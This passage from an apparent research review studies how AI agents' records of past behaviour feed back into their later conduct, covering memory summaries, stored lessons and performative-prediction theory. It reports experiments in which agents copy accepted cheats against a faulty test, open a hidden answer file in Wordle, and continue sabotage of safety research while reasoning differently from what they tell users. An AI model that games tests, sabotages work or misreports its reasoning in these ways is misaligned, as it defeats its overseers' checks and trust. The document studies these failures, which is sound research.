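Reinforcement appears strongest when the record shows a cheat that worked. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that correct code could not pass, and instructed them not to write code just to pass it. All 84 agents copied a cheat when the record presented it as a teammate's accepted work, and 72 of 84 copied the same cheat when the record presented it as their own earlier attempt. Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone.

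Part of this rise does not depend on seeing a cheat, since telling agents that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests made 30 of 68 cheat even with an empty record. The record also contained code that passed a test that could not be passed without cheating, so an agent might copy it simply because it worked. Such copying cannot explain all of the carryover, because agents who had seen an accepted cheat also cheated more on a new problem in the same conversation.

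Marking the cheat as wrong reduced copying but did not stop it. A note that an audit had reversed the acceptance lowered the copying rate from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, yet 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing one in the record. Claude Opus 5.5, however, never cheated when it could see an accepted cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

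In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) had agents play ten games of Wordle, a word-guessing puzzle, with a full memory of earlier games and access to files that included a hidden copy of the answer. Three of the five models tested cheated. They often needed several games to find the file, but after opening it once, they almost always opened it again.

A simpler explanation for what Roth and colleagues call "addictive" cheating is that an agent that has found the file knows where to look next time. Some runs may also have been more prone to cheating from the start, just as some conversations contain more questions that a model refuses. A better test would give every agent the file's location and vary only whether the record shows the agent using the file.

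Records can also discourage the conduct they describe. *Survival at Any Cost?* (2025) tested agents that could break a rule by drawing on a forbidden grid. A control system simulated stress hormones and, after each violation, added a note to the agent's memory that its cortisol had spiked. In a scenario with scarce resources, Qwen2.5-72B averaged 6.9 violations when the control system ran without the notes and 3.9 with them. The notes recorded a bad consequence as well as the violation, so the result doesn't show that a plain record of bad conduct would have the same effect.

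### Taking over work that has gone wrong

Agents increasingly continue work that another agent began. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) put agents in charge of a simulated investment fund and instructed them to pursue profit, while outside messages pressed them to put the environment first. They measured drift as roughly the share of the fund's money in investments that served the wrong goal. Bad conduct in this experiment means departing from the assigned goal, whatever that goal's merits.

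GPT-4o-mini, an older and weaker model, drifted under this pressure. The newer models showed little or no drift over 30 steps when they ran the fund from the start. The researchers then had them take over for ten steps from a run in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted, with its history in view. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash without thinking continued the drift and generally increased it. Thinking models resisted better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal.

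An inherited portfolio can keep the drift score high even when the new agent makes good decisions. In a longer simulation where the goal changed partway through, most models put new money into the right shares but did not sell the old ones. GPT-5-mini struggled to return fully to the goal until the prompt stated that the whole budget, including existing holdings, had to serve that goal. Some of the measured drift may therefore reflect uncertainty about whether to undo a predecessor's decisions. In a second simulation, where agents ranked emergency patients in a queue, most models recovered fully. That task involves simpler choices and leaves no portfolio to sell.

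Menon and colleagues also tested models on their own histories. A model pursued profit for 15 steps, then the researchers changed its instructions to make cutting emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without thinking consistently kept pursuing profit. With thinking, Claude usually switched, and the GPT and Gemini models switched reliably. This test is closer to a record loop than the others because the log is the model's own. The model was following its instructions when it pursued profit, so the test also shows that a record of good conduct can keep a model from following new instructions.

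*Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), tested more recent models on a more serious kind of misconduct. Four Claude models worked as research agents inside a fictional AI company, and none sabotaged the research unprompted. The testers then used another model to write histories in which an agent was already sabotaging the work, cut the histories off at various points, and gave them to the Claude models to continue.

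| Model | Actively continued the sabotage |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% |

For Mythos Preview, going from no sabotage to 7% gives a b of very roughly 0.07, if the history counts as a record of 100% sabotage. That is small, but when the history included reasoning about sabotage and Mythos Preview continued it, its reasoning differed from what it told the user in 65% of cases, compared with 5–8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A record built from such a model's own reports would make its conduct look better than it was.

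The test has two main limits. Another model wrote the histories, so the rates may not apply to a model reading its own log. All four models could also reliably tell the scenarios from real use when asked, so they may have behaved better than they would in real use. UK AISI advises caution interpreting the results.

### Why a one-step effect does not show a loop

On this evidence, b is usually positive. It is small in the small open models that played a character, and large in several OpenAI models that saw an accepted cheat. It can be close to zero in the newest Claude models, since Opus 4.7 continued no sabotage and Opus 5.5 copied no cheats. But that resistance depends on the instructions. Opus 4.7 was among the models that usually chose harm when asked to be consistent with a harmful history. No model in these experiments showed clear licensing. The evidence for compensation is two weak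 signs in small models, and the notes about cortisol worked by stating a downside.

In a self-reinforcing loop, the model's own conduct produces the record, but in nearly all of these experiments the researchers supply it. If a model never sabotages work after a clean history, its record stays clean. Its 7% sabotage rate after a bad history then matters only if that history comes from somewhere else, such as another agent or an attacker.

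Even when a model misbehaves on its own, measuring its response to one good and one bad record doesn't show where the loop will end up. Suppose the coding agent skips its tests in 5% of jobs after reading a record with a 0% skip rate, and in 25% of jobs after reading one with a 100% skip rate. On average, b is 0.2. If the response rises in a straight line between those points, an agent that starts with a 100% record will drop to 25%, then 10%, then 7%, and settle at about 6%, so the bad start has no lasting effect.

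But the response could also be a step. The agent might skip its tests in 5% of jobs when the summary shows a skip rate below 15%, and in 25% when it shows a higher one. An experimenter who tried only 0% and 100% would get the same two results, but this loop has two fixed points, at 5% and 25%, and a few unlucky early jobs could determine which one the agent ends up at. Such steps are plausible, because when Rodríguez Salgado varied the number of harmful actions in the history while asking for consistency, some models switched abruptly after the first harmful action and others only after the second or third.

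## What changes when past behaviour is summarised?

An agent that works across many sessions usually reads a summary of its log, because the full log soon becomes too long for the context. Summarising changes the record before the agent responds to it, and can turn a chance event into a standing rule or a mistake into advice. If each summary replaces the one before, the record can drift away from what the agent did and towards what the summariser tends to write.

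### From two events to a habit

Suppose the coding agent did 40 jobs last month. In two of them, the user wanted the work within ten minutes, and the agent skipped the tests but reported that they had passed. The summariser, which may be the same model, writes "Tends to skip tests", when an accurate note would be "Skipped tests twice under time pressure".

When a summariser turns two skipped test runs in 40 jobs into the statement that an agent "tends to" skip tests, it leaves out the 38 jobs in which the agent ran them and presents two past events as a lasting habit. It also replaces the cause suggested by the log, a deadline, with the agent's character. Two skips in 40 jobs are compatible with a true rate of about 1% to 17%, but "tends to" doesn't show how little evidence there was.

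*KVMem* (2026), which describes a memory system for long agent sessions, expresses the loss of detail formally. A summariser C can turn two different histories H₁ and H₂ into the same summary, so that C(H₁) = C(H₂), and an agent that sees only the summary can't tell which history happened. For example, an agent that skipped the tests in 2 of 40 jobs and one that skipped them in 20 could both be summarised as "Tends to skip tests". According to *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026), compression discards specific numbers, edge cases and exceptions first, in favour of broad patterns.

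Summarising a recorded rate in words can make the agent's behaviour change abruptly at a threshold, which can give the loop two fixed points. If the summariser switches from "Usually runs tests" to "Tends to skip tests" when the recorded skip rate reaches 15%, the agent's behaviour may jump at that point, even if it would have responded smoothly to the exact figures.

### Chance failures in written lessons

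A sound decision can fail by chance. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested whether models turn such failures into lessons that affect their next decision.

The test used 256 invented routine jobs, such as sending invoices, each with two interchangeable tools. A log covered the last 180 to 365 runs of each tool. The better tool had succeeded in 80–93% of its runs and the worse one in 50–70%. In a scripted previous run, an agent chose the better tool and hit a temporary error. A model read that run and wrote a lesson from it, following ReasoningBank's instructions for failed attempts. A new session of the same model then received the log, the result of the previous run and one memory item, and chose a tool for the next run.

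The 11 models chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time on average when the memory item was the lesson from the failure, and 0.4% of the time when it was an irrelevant fact or a lesson written as if the same run had succeeded. Every session included the full log, in which one more failure barely changes the odds. The lesson added no observations beyond those in the log and the reported result.

Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never chose the worse tool after reading the lesson, and two smaller models from the same companies chose it in 3% and 5% of cases. The table shows how often the other six models chose it after the chance failure. It also includes results for two alternative instructions for writing lessons. The first was to judge whether the decision was sound given what was known beforehand. The second was a neutral instruction, used after both successes and failures,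 that allowed the writer to conclude that nothing needed to change.

| Model | Lesson, standard instructions | Lesson, neutral instruction | Lesson, judging the decision | Irrelevant fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1% | 6.6% | 33.1% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7% | 3.1% | 16.0% | 0.0% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 18.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
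| Kimi K3 | 12.5% | 0.4% | 10.5% | 0.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 10.5% | 6.3% | 2.0% | 0.0% |

Across all 11 models, judging the decision lowered the rate to 7.5%, and the neutral instruction lowered it to 3.1%. But every failure in the test was harmless noise. Instructions that stop a model from reacting to noise might also stop it from noticing that a tool has really broken.

The lessons show some of the distortions described above. In one, Grok 4.7 dismissed the log, writing "Historical success rate is a weak tie-break, not a health check." It also advised switching tools after an error within a run, but the next session applied this advice to its first choice in a new run. The harm can therefore come from a writer who generalises too far or from a reader who ignores the conditions on the advice. Summarising doesn't have to cause these errors. In another lesson, Claude Opus 5.5 described the failure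 as "expected variance (roughly 1 in 8 runs)" and advised keeping the better tool.

Lessons from lucky successes had almost no effect. When the scripted agent had chosen the worse tool and it happened to work, models chose that tool 0.4% of the time with the lesson and 0.3% with an irrelevant fact. The instructions may explain the difference, because after a failure the writer was told to work out why the run failed, which presupposes a fault to correct. Nakayashiki did not test this explanation, and the scripts also differed, since only the agent that chose the better tool gave a reason.

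Only part of the 11.6% is clearly error. The lesson raised the rate by about 4 percentage points in the half of the jobs where the log included a statement that failures were independent one-off events. It raised the rate by about 18 points in the other half, but without that statement, the failures could be reasonable grounds to suspect that the tool had developed a fault.

The lesson's effect also depended on a recent failure. When models read the same lesson after a successful run, they chose the worse tool only 0.2% of the time. In a loop where models read their own records, this pattern would lead them to choose the worse tool briefly after each failure instead of switching to it permanently. But models read only one lesson, once, in each session, so the test does not show what happens as lessons accumulate.

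### The self-confirmation trap

Nakayashiki's models criticised a good decision because it had failed, but models can also defend their mistakes. *Beyond Self-Reflection* (Zhu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) defines the self-confirmation trap as a case where an agent makes an error, endorses or excuses it when reflecting, and stores the result as guidance.

In one example, the rules of a task forbid using travel certificates to pay for reservation changes. The agent tries to pay with one anyway, and the system rejects the payment. The agent concludes that it did the steps in the wrong order, and stores advice to reorder them and try again. This lesson is a trap because it repeats a mistake the agent has already made, by still recommending the forbidden payment. An accurate note of the rejected payment would not be a trap, nor would a mistake that first appeared in the lesson. The trap depends on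 how leniently a model grades its own work, and that leniency also affects the long-run share of wrong records.

Zhu and colleagues tried to prevent this by dividing the work among three models. Two of them each attempt a task twice. In the independent distillation step, the third compares the four attempts and drafts lessons. The first two models then review each lesson separately, and the system stores it only if both approve. Three human annotators, who did not know which method had produced each lesson, labelled lessons from retail customer-service tasks where at least one attempt had failed.

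| How the lesson was produced | Share of lessons that were traps |
|---|---|
| One attempt, same model reflects on it | 22% |
| ReasoningBank, one attempt | 16% |
| ReasoningBank, one model compares four attempts | 11% |
| Independent distillation and review | 5% |

The paper does not give the number of lessons behind these percentages, so their precision is unclear. It reports separately on the review step. In one pool of draft lessons, 80% were correct. Among those that both reviewers approved, 96.5% were correct, compared with 90–92% for either reviewer alone. However, requiring both approvals also threw out 18% of the correct lessons.

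Review helped more when a separate model had drafted the lessons. On retail tasks that the agents had already met while building the memory, adding review to that system raised success from 87.1% to 88.6%. Adding two reviewers to the system in which one model compared four attempts raised success only from 86.0% to 86.4%. An agent without memory scored 82.2%. These differences are small and have no error ranges, and the two systems also differed in other ways.

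To test whether traps affect behaviour, the researchers picked retail tasks on which an agent retrieved a confirmed trap. With the stored lesson, the agent repeated the error in 50% of 60 runs. The rate fell to 30% when they removed the lesson and to 20% when they corrected it. The agent was evidently prone to this error even without the lesson, but the lesson made the error more likely.

Song, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hippo* that an agent can also reach the right result through faulty reasoning, then draw a lesson from that reasoning. In their tests, an agent that kept adding lessons without merging or revising them improved at first, but eventually did worse than an agent with no memory. Their system compares several attempts at a task, and merges or replaces old lessons when new ones overlap or conflict with them. With GPT-5.6 Sol, it completed 72.9% of a set of web tasks,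 compared with 64.2% for the same model without memory.

### How a deleted rule can come back

Suppose the coding agent's memory contains the rule "Small edits don't need tests". The agent retrieves the rule, skips the tests after a small edit, and happens to break nothing, and the system stores the log of that job. Later someone deletes the rule, but a summariser processes the log, finds that the small edit succeeded without tests, and writes much the same rule again, without needing the old rule as input. Wang and colleagues call this error reproduction.

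They looked for this pattern in their agents' memories. They flagged a rule as harmful if an agent's success rate was at least 5 percentage points lower on tasks where it retrieved the rule than on tasks where it did not. In most of the six settings, new rules were more likely to be flagged if they came from logs of tasks in which the agent had seen a flagged rule. The largest gap was 55 percentage points.

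Task difficulty could also explain this association. Agents may be more likely to retrieve certain rules on difficult tasks and may also fail those tasks more often, so both the old rules and the new ones would look harmful even if neither caused any failures. The researchers also give no group sizes for the comparison. To test for causation, researchers could place a faulty rule in the context for some tasks but not others, remove it, and compare the rules that a summariser later draws from the two sets of logs.

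### Raw logs, stored rules or both

Wang and colleagues have stronger evidence on whether storing rules helps. They compared four memory designs over ten rounds of 50 training tasks, covering household jobs in a text simulator, online shopping and school science. One design retrieved raw trajectories, one retrieved abstractions and one retrieved both. The fourth kept only raw trajectories and task outcomes. For each new task, it either showed the agent relevant trajectories or used them to write guidance that it discarded after use.

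The table gives the percentage of new tasks completed at the end, averaged over the three kinds of task. It also includes Reflexion, Shinn and colleagues' method in which an agent keeps notes on its failures, and an agent without memory.

| Memory | Llama-4-Scout | Qwen3-Coder-Next | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0 | 44.5 | 53.4 |
| Reflexion notes | 38.3 | 56.2 | 64.2 |
| Raw trajectories | 35.6 | 59.6 | 65.2 |
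| Abstractions | 33.0 | 52.3 | 61.6 |
| Both | 25.3 | 55.1 | 67.6 |
| Raw trajectories, guidance discarded after use | 43.9 | 67.5 | 68.2 |

On average, every memory design did better than no memory, but abstractions did worse than raw trajectories in seven of the nine model-task pairs. Combining abstractions with raw trajectories worked worst for Llama-4-Scout, the weakest model, whose success rate on the science tasks was 7.2%, compared with 9.4% without memory. With Gemma, the combination nearly matched the best design.

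The fourth design also chose between different ways of using its trajectories, which could explain some of its lead. A narrower test changed only whether the system stored the guidance it wrote. In the household tasks, Llama-4-Scout completed 54.7% when the system discarded the guidance and 26.7% when it stored it. Qwen3-Coder-Next completed 96.0% and 92.7%, respectively. Both models also did better in the shopping tasks when the system discarded the guidance. Storing guidance therefore hurt performance in these settings, but the test doesn't show that error reproduction was the cause. Advice written for one task may be wrong for another, or may take up room in the context. Even when the system discards the guidance, the trajectory it influenced stays in memory.

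Stored reflections can still help. Reflexion notes beat raw trajectories on average for Llama-4-Scout, and gave Gemma the best result of any method in the household tasks, at 98.0%. Accuracy mattered a great deal in a separate test on 30 tasks, where Qwen3-Coder-Next completed 23% without stored skills, 40% with correct ones and 20% with incorrect ones. The drop from 23% to 20% is only about one task, so the test is stronger evidence that correct skills help than that incorrect ones do harm.

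Filtering skills before storing them had mixed results. When GPT-5.5 checked each new skill, success in the shopping tasks rose from 38.7% to 46.0%. But when the approved skills were permanently added to the design that writes guidance for each task and then discards it, success fell from 56.0% to 44.0%. Even skills that pass a check can be worse than guidance written for the task at hand.

### When each summary replaces the last

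Many agents summarise their summaries. As *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out, each compaction works on text that already contains the output of earlier ones, so it can only lose more of the original information. It can still add new claims, and if the original log is no longer available, the agent has nothing to check them against when it writes later summaries.

This is a transmission chain, like the game of telephone. Language researchers have a mathematical account of such chains, called iterated learning, in which each learner picks up a language from the previous learner's sentences and then produces sentences for the next. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, worked out where this process leads if learners use Bayes' rule to combine evidence with a prior, which is how likely they think each possibility is before seeing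 any evidence.

In the case of an agent's record, the learner is a summariser that reads a note d, forms a belief h about the agent, and writes the next note. Let p(h) be the prior and p(d|h) the probability of writing note d when holding belief h. By Bayes' rule, a summariser that reads d should give belief h the probability

p(h|d) = p(d|h) p(h) ÷ p(d)

where p(d) is the overall probability of the note under the prior. Suppose each summariser draws its belief at random with these probabilities. If the beliefs at one step are distributed according to the prior, the notes follow p(d), and the probability of belief h at the next step is the sum of p(h|d) p(d) over all notes, which is p(h) again. The prior therefore reproduces itself, so it is a fixed point. Griffiths and Kalish show that the chain approaches it from any start, unless it can get stuck in some beliefs or cycles through them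 in a regular rhythm.

Suppose a summariser believes, before reading anything, that 80% of agents are careless about tests and 20% are careful, and the note it writes matches its belief 90% of the time. After reading a note that describes a careless agent, it puts the probability that the agent is careless at 97%. After reading one that describes a careful agent, it still puts that probability at 31%. The table shows this probability after several rewrites.

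| Starting belief | 1 rewrite | 2 rewrites | 3 rewrites | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | 91% | 86% | 83% | 80% |
| Careful | 37% | 57% | 68% | 80% |

Each rewrite multiplies the gap between the rows by 0.53, so the gap is about 4 percentage points after five rewrites. The mathematics is the same as for the two-state chain of refusals, with a trace of 1.53. Here, though, the agent's actual conduct is not used after the first note, so the influence of the original record fades and the summariser alone determines the value the chain approaches.

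The result is different if the summariser always adopts the most likely belief instead of drawing one at random. Griffiths and Kalish found that the outcome then depends on the quality of the information passed along as well as on the prior. In the example, where notes match beliefs 90% of the time, the summariser would follow whatever note it read, and the chain would spend half its time on each belief. If notes matched only 70% of the time, the summariser's 80% prior belief that the agent was careless would outweigh any note, and it would reach that conclusion every time. Always adopting the most likely belief may be closer to practice. Wang and colleagues, for example, ran their summariser at the setting that favours its most likely output.

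A chain's starting point can also have a lasting effect. If each of two descriptions is so stable that every later summariser copies it exactly, the chain stays with whichever one it reaches first. Such states, which Griffiths and Kalish call sinks, are one way early behaviour can become locked in.

Kalish (2007) tested the prediction on chains of people. Each person learned how one quantity depended on another, and their answers became the examples for the next person. According to *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026), the chains settled on upward-sloping straight lines within one to four people, whatever the first person saw. That paper also cites evidence of similar behaviour in learners that do not follow Bayes' rule, which is relevant because a language model shouldn't be expected to follow it exactly. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context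 Learning* (2024) uses such chains to draw out a model's prior assumptions.

Having the summariser also read the latest raw log each time limits the drift, because evidence of the agent's actual behaviour keeps entering the record. But when b is positive, the agent's latest behaviour may already have moved towards the drifting summary it has been reading.

### The telephone game with language models

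In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) passed 20 human-written texts through chains of 50 steps. At each step, a fresh copy of the model saw only the previous output and an instruction to rephrase it, take inspiration from it or continue it. The researchers tested six models, ran five chains for each combination of text, instruction and model, and used software to score every output for toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length.

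They then fitted a straight line relating each score at the end of the chain to its value at the start:

final score = I + s × initial score

The slope s is like b measured over 50 steps. Differences between the starting texts persist if s is near 1 and disappear if it is near 0. When s is between −1 and 1, repeating the process leads to a fixed point at I ÷ (1 − s), which Perez and colleagues call an attractor. They found one for every combination of model, instruction and score.

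The pull was weakest when models had to rephrase the text without changing its meaning, and strongest when they could continue it freely. Toxicity quickly fell close to zero, but rephrasing largely preserved the range of positivity scores. A summariser told to preserve facts is probably closer to rephrasing, and one told to extract insights has more freedom to drift.

Results from a single step poorly predicted results over the whole chain. On one task, Mistral-7B's text was less toxic than Llama3-8B's at the first step, but by the ninth step Llama3-8B's was much less toxic. Checking one summary for accuracy may therefore miss a small bias that builds up over many summaries. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) reports that distortion also builds up when models repeatedly translate a text between languages.

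These experiments used older models, and none of the three instructions asked for a summary. The straight-line method also allows for only one attractor, yet the positivity scores of both Llama 3 models ended up in two clusters. If a chain has two attractors, where it ends could still depend on where it started.

*What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) predicts that errors from repeated, irreversible summarising will grow faster than the number of summaries, because a stored mistake also influences what the system retrieves for the next summary. It predicts no such growth for a memory that keeps raw copies and can go back to them when a later task needs a missing detail. For the coding agent, using such a memory would mean counting skipped tests from the original logs each time, instead of rewriting last month's summary, "Tends to skip tests".

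## When does the theory of performative prediction say that a loop settles?

A loop settles if every round shrinks the gap between any two starting points by at least some fixed proportion. The coding agent's one-number loop meets this condition if b stays between −1 and 1, by at least some fixed margin, at every recorded rate. The loop can settle as firmly at a bad rate as at a good one. Researchers proved similar guarantees for models that developers retrain on data the models have influenced, but only some of that theory carries over to an agent that reads its own notes.

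### Predictions that change what they predict

A bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge the applicant more interest, which makes default more likely. A navigation service that predicts light traffic on a road sends drivers there and causes a jam. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call such predictions performative and ask what happens when developers keep retraining a model on the data it has helped to produce.

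Ordinary machine learning assumes that the data come from a source the model can't affect. Perdomo and colleagues replace that source with a distribution map, D, which depends on the model's parameters, θ, the numbers that training adjusts. D(θ) is the distribution of data that appears once people use the model with those parameters. For the bank, D(θ) describes the applicants and defaults that result from lending according to θ.

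Training chooses the parameters with the lowest loss, a score for how badly a model fits the data. In repeated retraining, developers deploy a model θₜ, collect data from D(θₜ), and fit the next model to those data:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ with the lowest average loss on D(θₜ)

A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data its own deployment produces returns it unchanged. Such a model is a fixed point of retraining and the best fit to that data. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest loss when every candidate is scored on the data it would produce if deployed.

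Perdomo and colleagues show the difference with a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. Suppose the forecaster gives heads a probability f, and the coin lands heads with probability 0.6 + 0.2f. A forecaster who starts at 0.7 sees heads 74% of the time, changes the forecast to 0.74, then to 0.748, and approaches 0.75. That forecast is stable, because 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.75 is 0.75.

The optimal forecast is about 0.83, although the coin then lands heads only 77% of the time. The higher forecast is further from the true probability, but it makes the coin more predictable, so the average squared error falls from 0.188 to 0.183. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's survey *Performative Prediction* (2023) distinguishes two ways of reducing error. Learning fits the current data better, while steering changes the data to make it easier to predict.

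Stability is also much easier to check than optimality. As Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) explain in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a developer can test whether a model is stable by retraining it once on the data it produced. To check that it is optimal, the developer would need to know what data every other possible model would have produced.

### The convergence theorem

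Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model under three conditions:

- **Sensitivity:** A small change in the model causes only a small change in the data. If two models are a distance d apart, their data distributions are at most εd apart. The distance between distributions is the earth mover's distance, which is the least average movement needed to turn one into the other. For yes-or-no outcomes, it is just the difference in the probability of a yes.
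- **Strong convexity:** The loss, plotted against the parameters, is a bowl that curves upwards everywhere by at least an amount γ. It has one lowest point and no flat floor.
- **Smoothness:** A small change in the data or the parameters causes only a small change in the slope of the bowl, at most β times as large.

The theorem combines the three constants into one number, ρ = εβ ÷ γ, and guarantees convergence if ρ is below 1.

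The proof compares two models a distance d apart. By sensitivity, their data are at most εd apart. By smoothness, the two sets of data give bowls whose slopes differ by at most βεd at any point. This difference acts like a tilt, which moves a bowl's lowest point. The lowest point moves less in a steeper bowl, so strong convexity limits the movement to βεd ÷ γ, or ρd. Retraining therefore turns two models a distance d apart into two models at most ρd apart. A map that shrinks all distances like this is called a contraction.

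If one of the two models is the stable one, retraining leaves it unchanged and moves the other closer to it. After t rounds, the gap between them is at most ρᵗ times the original. For squared error, β and γ are equal, so ρ is the sensitivity. In the coin example, ρ is 0.2, and the gaps to 0.75 are 0.05, 0.01, 0.002 and so on.

Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues (2024) proved in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* that this rate can't be improved in general, because some problems converge exactly that slowly. They also found that training on older data as well as the latest can make more problems converge. Under a related set of conditions, averaging the last two rounds of data raised the limit from 1 to about 1.155.

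### When a condition fails

Without strong convexity, retraining can fail to converge however weak the feedback is. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which the loss is a straight line instead of a bowl. A sloping line is lowest at one end of the allowed range, so a slight change in slope can move the best model to the other end. Retraining then jumps between −1 and 1 forever, although a stable model exists at 0. A loss that curves upwards but isn't smooth can also prevent convergence.

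If the response to the model jumps, there may be no stable model. Farina and Perdomo (2026) point out in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* that such jumps are common in practice because institutions act on cut-offs. For example, schools in Wisconsin gave extra help to pupils whose predicted chance of graduating fell below a threshold, and the actual chance of graduating jumped at that point.

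When ρ is 1 or more, there may be a stable model that retraining can't reach, and other methods may not find it efficiently either. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) shows that when ρ is just above 1, finding even an approximately stable model is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, a problem with no known efficient solution. This holds even for squared error and data that respond linearly to the model. However, the result is about worst cases with many parameters. For a loop with one number, such as the coding agent's skip rate, anyone who knows the response can find the fixed points by graphing it.

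### A stable signal under strong feedback

The theorem treats the model's influence as a disturbance that has to be small. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) studies models whose influence is large, and assumes that part of the outcome doesn't depend on the model. For example, the time people spend watching a video may depend partly on its quality and partly on the platform's prediction of that time, because the platform displays videos with high predictions more prominently.

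Let f* be the quality of a video, α the weight of quality in the outcome, and fₜ the predicted watch time in round t. The average watch time is then αf* + b fₜ, where b is the feedback coefficient. Training on squared error makes the next prediction equal to this average:

fₜ₊₁ = αf* + b fₜ

This update is affine, meaning that it is a constant plus a multiple of the current value. Its fixed point is αf* ÷ (1 − b), and each round multiplies the gap between the prediction and the fixed point by b. The predictions converge from any start if b is between −1 and 1. For instance, if clicks depended 90% on display ranking and 10% on item quality, the gap would shrink by a tenth per round, and the predictions would settle on item quality. It would take 22 rounds to remove 90% of the initial gap.

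For stronger feedback, Hardt adds regularisation, a penalty that makes large predictions costly. With a penalty of strength δ, the update becomes

fₜ₊₁ = (αf* + b fₜ) ÷ (1 + δ)

The loop now converges if the size of b is below 1 + δ. With b = 3 and no penalty, the gap would triple in each round. A penalty of δ = 6 instead multiplies the gap by 3 ÷ 7, or about 0.43, in each round. Developers normally use regularisation to stop a model from fitting chance patterns in its training data, but here it weakens the feedback.

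Regularisation also moves the fixed point, to αf* ÷ (1 + δ − b). The predictions are then proportional to quality but at the wrong scale, which is good enough for ranking videos but not for estimating how long people will watch them. Even the ranking can be wrong if b differs between videos. With no penalty, the prediction for a video with b = 0.9 settles at ten times its quality term, while the prediction for a video with b = 0.5 settles at twice its quality term. The first video would rank higher even if its quality were only a third as great.

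Hardt applies the same reasoning to language models trained partly on text from earlier models. If a fixed share of each round's training text is fresh human text, the gap between the model and the human text shrinks by that share every round. If developers keep all the old text in a growing pool, the gap shrinks much more slowly. When each addition is half human and half generated, the gap is roughly proportional to one over the square root of the number of rounds, so cutting it to a tenth takes about a hundred times as many rounds. These results assume that every model matches its training text exactly. Real models learn from limited samples and can lose rare words and facts from one round to the next.

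### Three versions of the coding agent

The coding agent's loop has the same form. With x as its recorded skip rate, the next rate is

x(next) = a + b·x

where a is the rate after a clean record. The fixed point is a ÷ (1 − b). The table shows three versions of the agent, chosen so that each has a fixed point at 20%. The third appears twice, with different starting rates.

| a | b | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 10 | Long run |
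|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 60% | 40% | 30% | 25% | 20% | 20% |
| 0.01 | 0.95 | 60% | 58% | 56% | 54% | 44% | 20% |
| −0.04 | 1.2 | 21% | 21.2% | 21.4% | 21.7% | 26% | 100% |
| −0.04 | 1.2 | 19% | 18.8% | 18.6% | 18.3% | 14% | 0% |

With b = 0.5, half of the gap disappears each round, and the agent is within a percentage point of 20% after six rounds. With b = 0.95, getting that close takes 72 rounds, so someone who watched for only ten could easily and wrongly conclude that a bad start had permanently fixed the agent's behaviour.

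With b = 1.2, each round widens the gap by a fifth. An agent that starts at exactly 20% would stay there if nothing disturbed it, but any deviation grows until the rate reaches 0% or 100%. Ordinary variation in the first batch is enough to cause this lock-in, so the extreme the agent reaches depends on chance. If b is negative, the rate alternates above and below the fixed point.

Chance also matters when the loop converges. If each summary covers 40 jobs, the recorded rate keeps moving around its average of 20%. Its standard deviation (roughly, its typical distance from that average) is about 7 percentage points when b is 0.5 and 18 when b is 0.95. When b is 0.95, a run of bad luck takes many rounds to fade, and more may arrive in the meantime. Perdomo and colleagues prove a general version of this for retraining on limited data. With enough data per round, the model gets close to the stable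 point and stays close, without settling exactly on it.

Hardt shows how to recover b from two updates. In an affine loop without regularisation, b is the second change divided by the first. The first agent's rate goes from 60% to 40% to 30%, so the changes are −20 and −10 points, and b is 0.5. The constant a is then 40% − 0.5 × 60%, or 10%. The method also works when the loop is running away. For example, rates of 21%, 21.2% and 21.44% give b = 1.2.

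In practice, two updates would reveal little about the coding agent. Chance moves a rate measured over 40 jobs by 6 to 8 percentage points, which is almost as large as the second change. The formula also fails if the jobs get harder between rounds, because the effect of the added difficulty then looks like feedback. Giving many copies of the agent the same jobs but different recorded rates would measure b more reliably, and at several rates instead of one.

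### Loops with memory

In the basic theory, the data distribution depends only on the model currently deployed. But a behaviour record usually keeps old entries, so its next state also depends on its last one. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2020) extends the theory to such cases by replacing the distribution map with a transition map, which takes the current model and the previous data distribution and returns the next distribution. A loop has settled when it reaches a stable pair, meaning a distribution that doesn't change while the model is in use and a model that fits that distribution best.

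The condition for convergence is stricter when new data depends on old data as well as on the model. If ε limits both influences, ε(1 + β ÷ γ) must be below 1. For squared error, this means that ε must be below 0.5, whereas it only has to be below 1 when old data has no influence.

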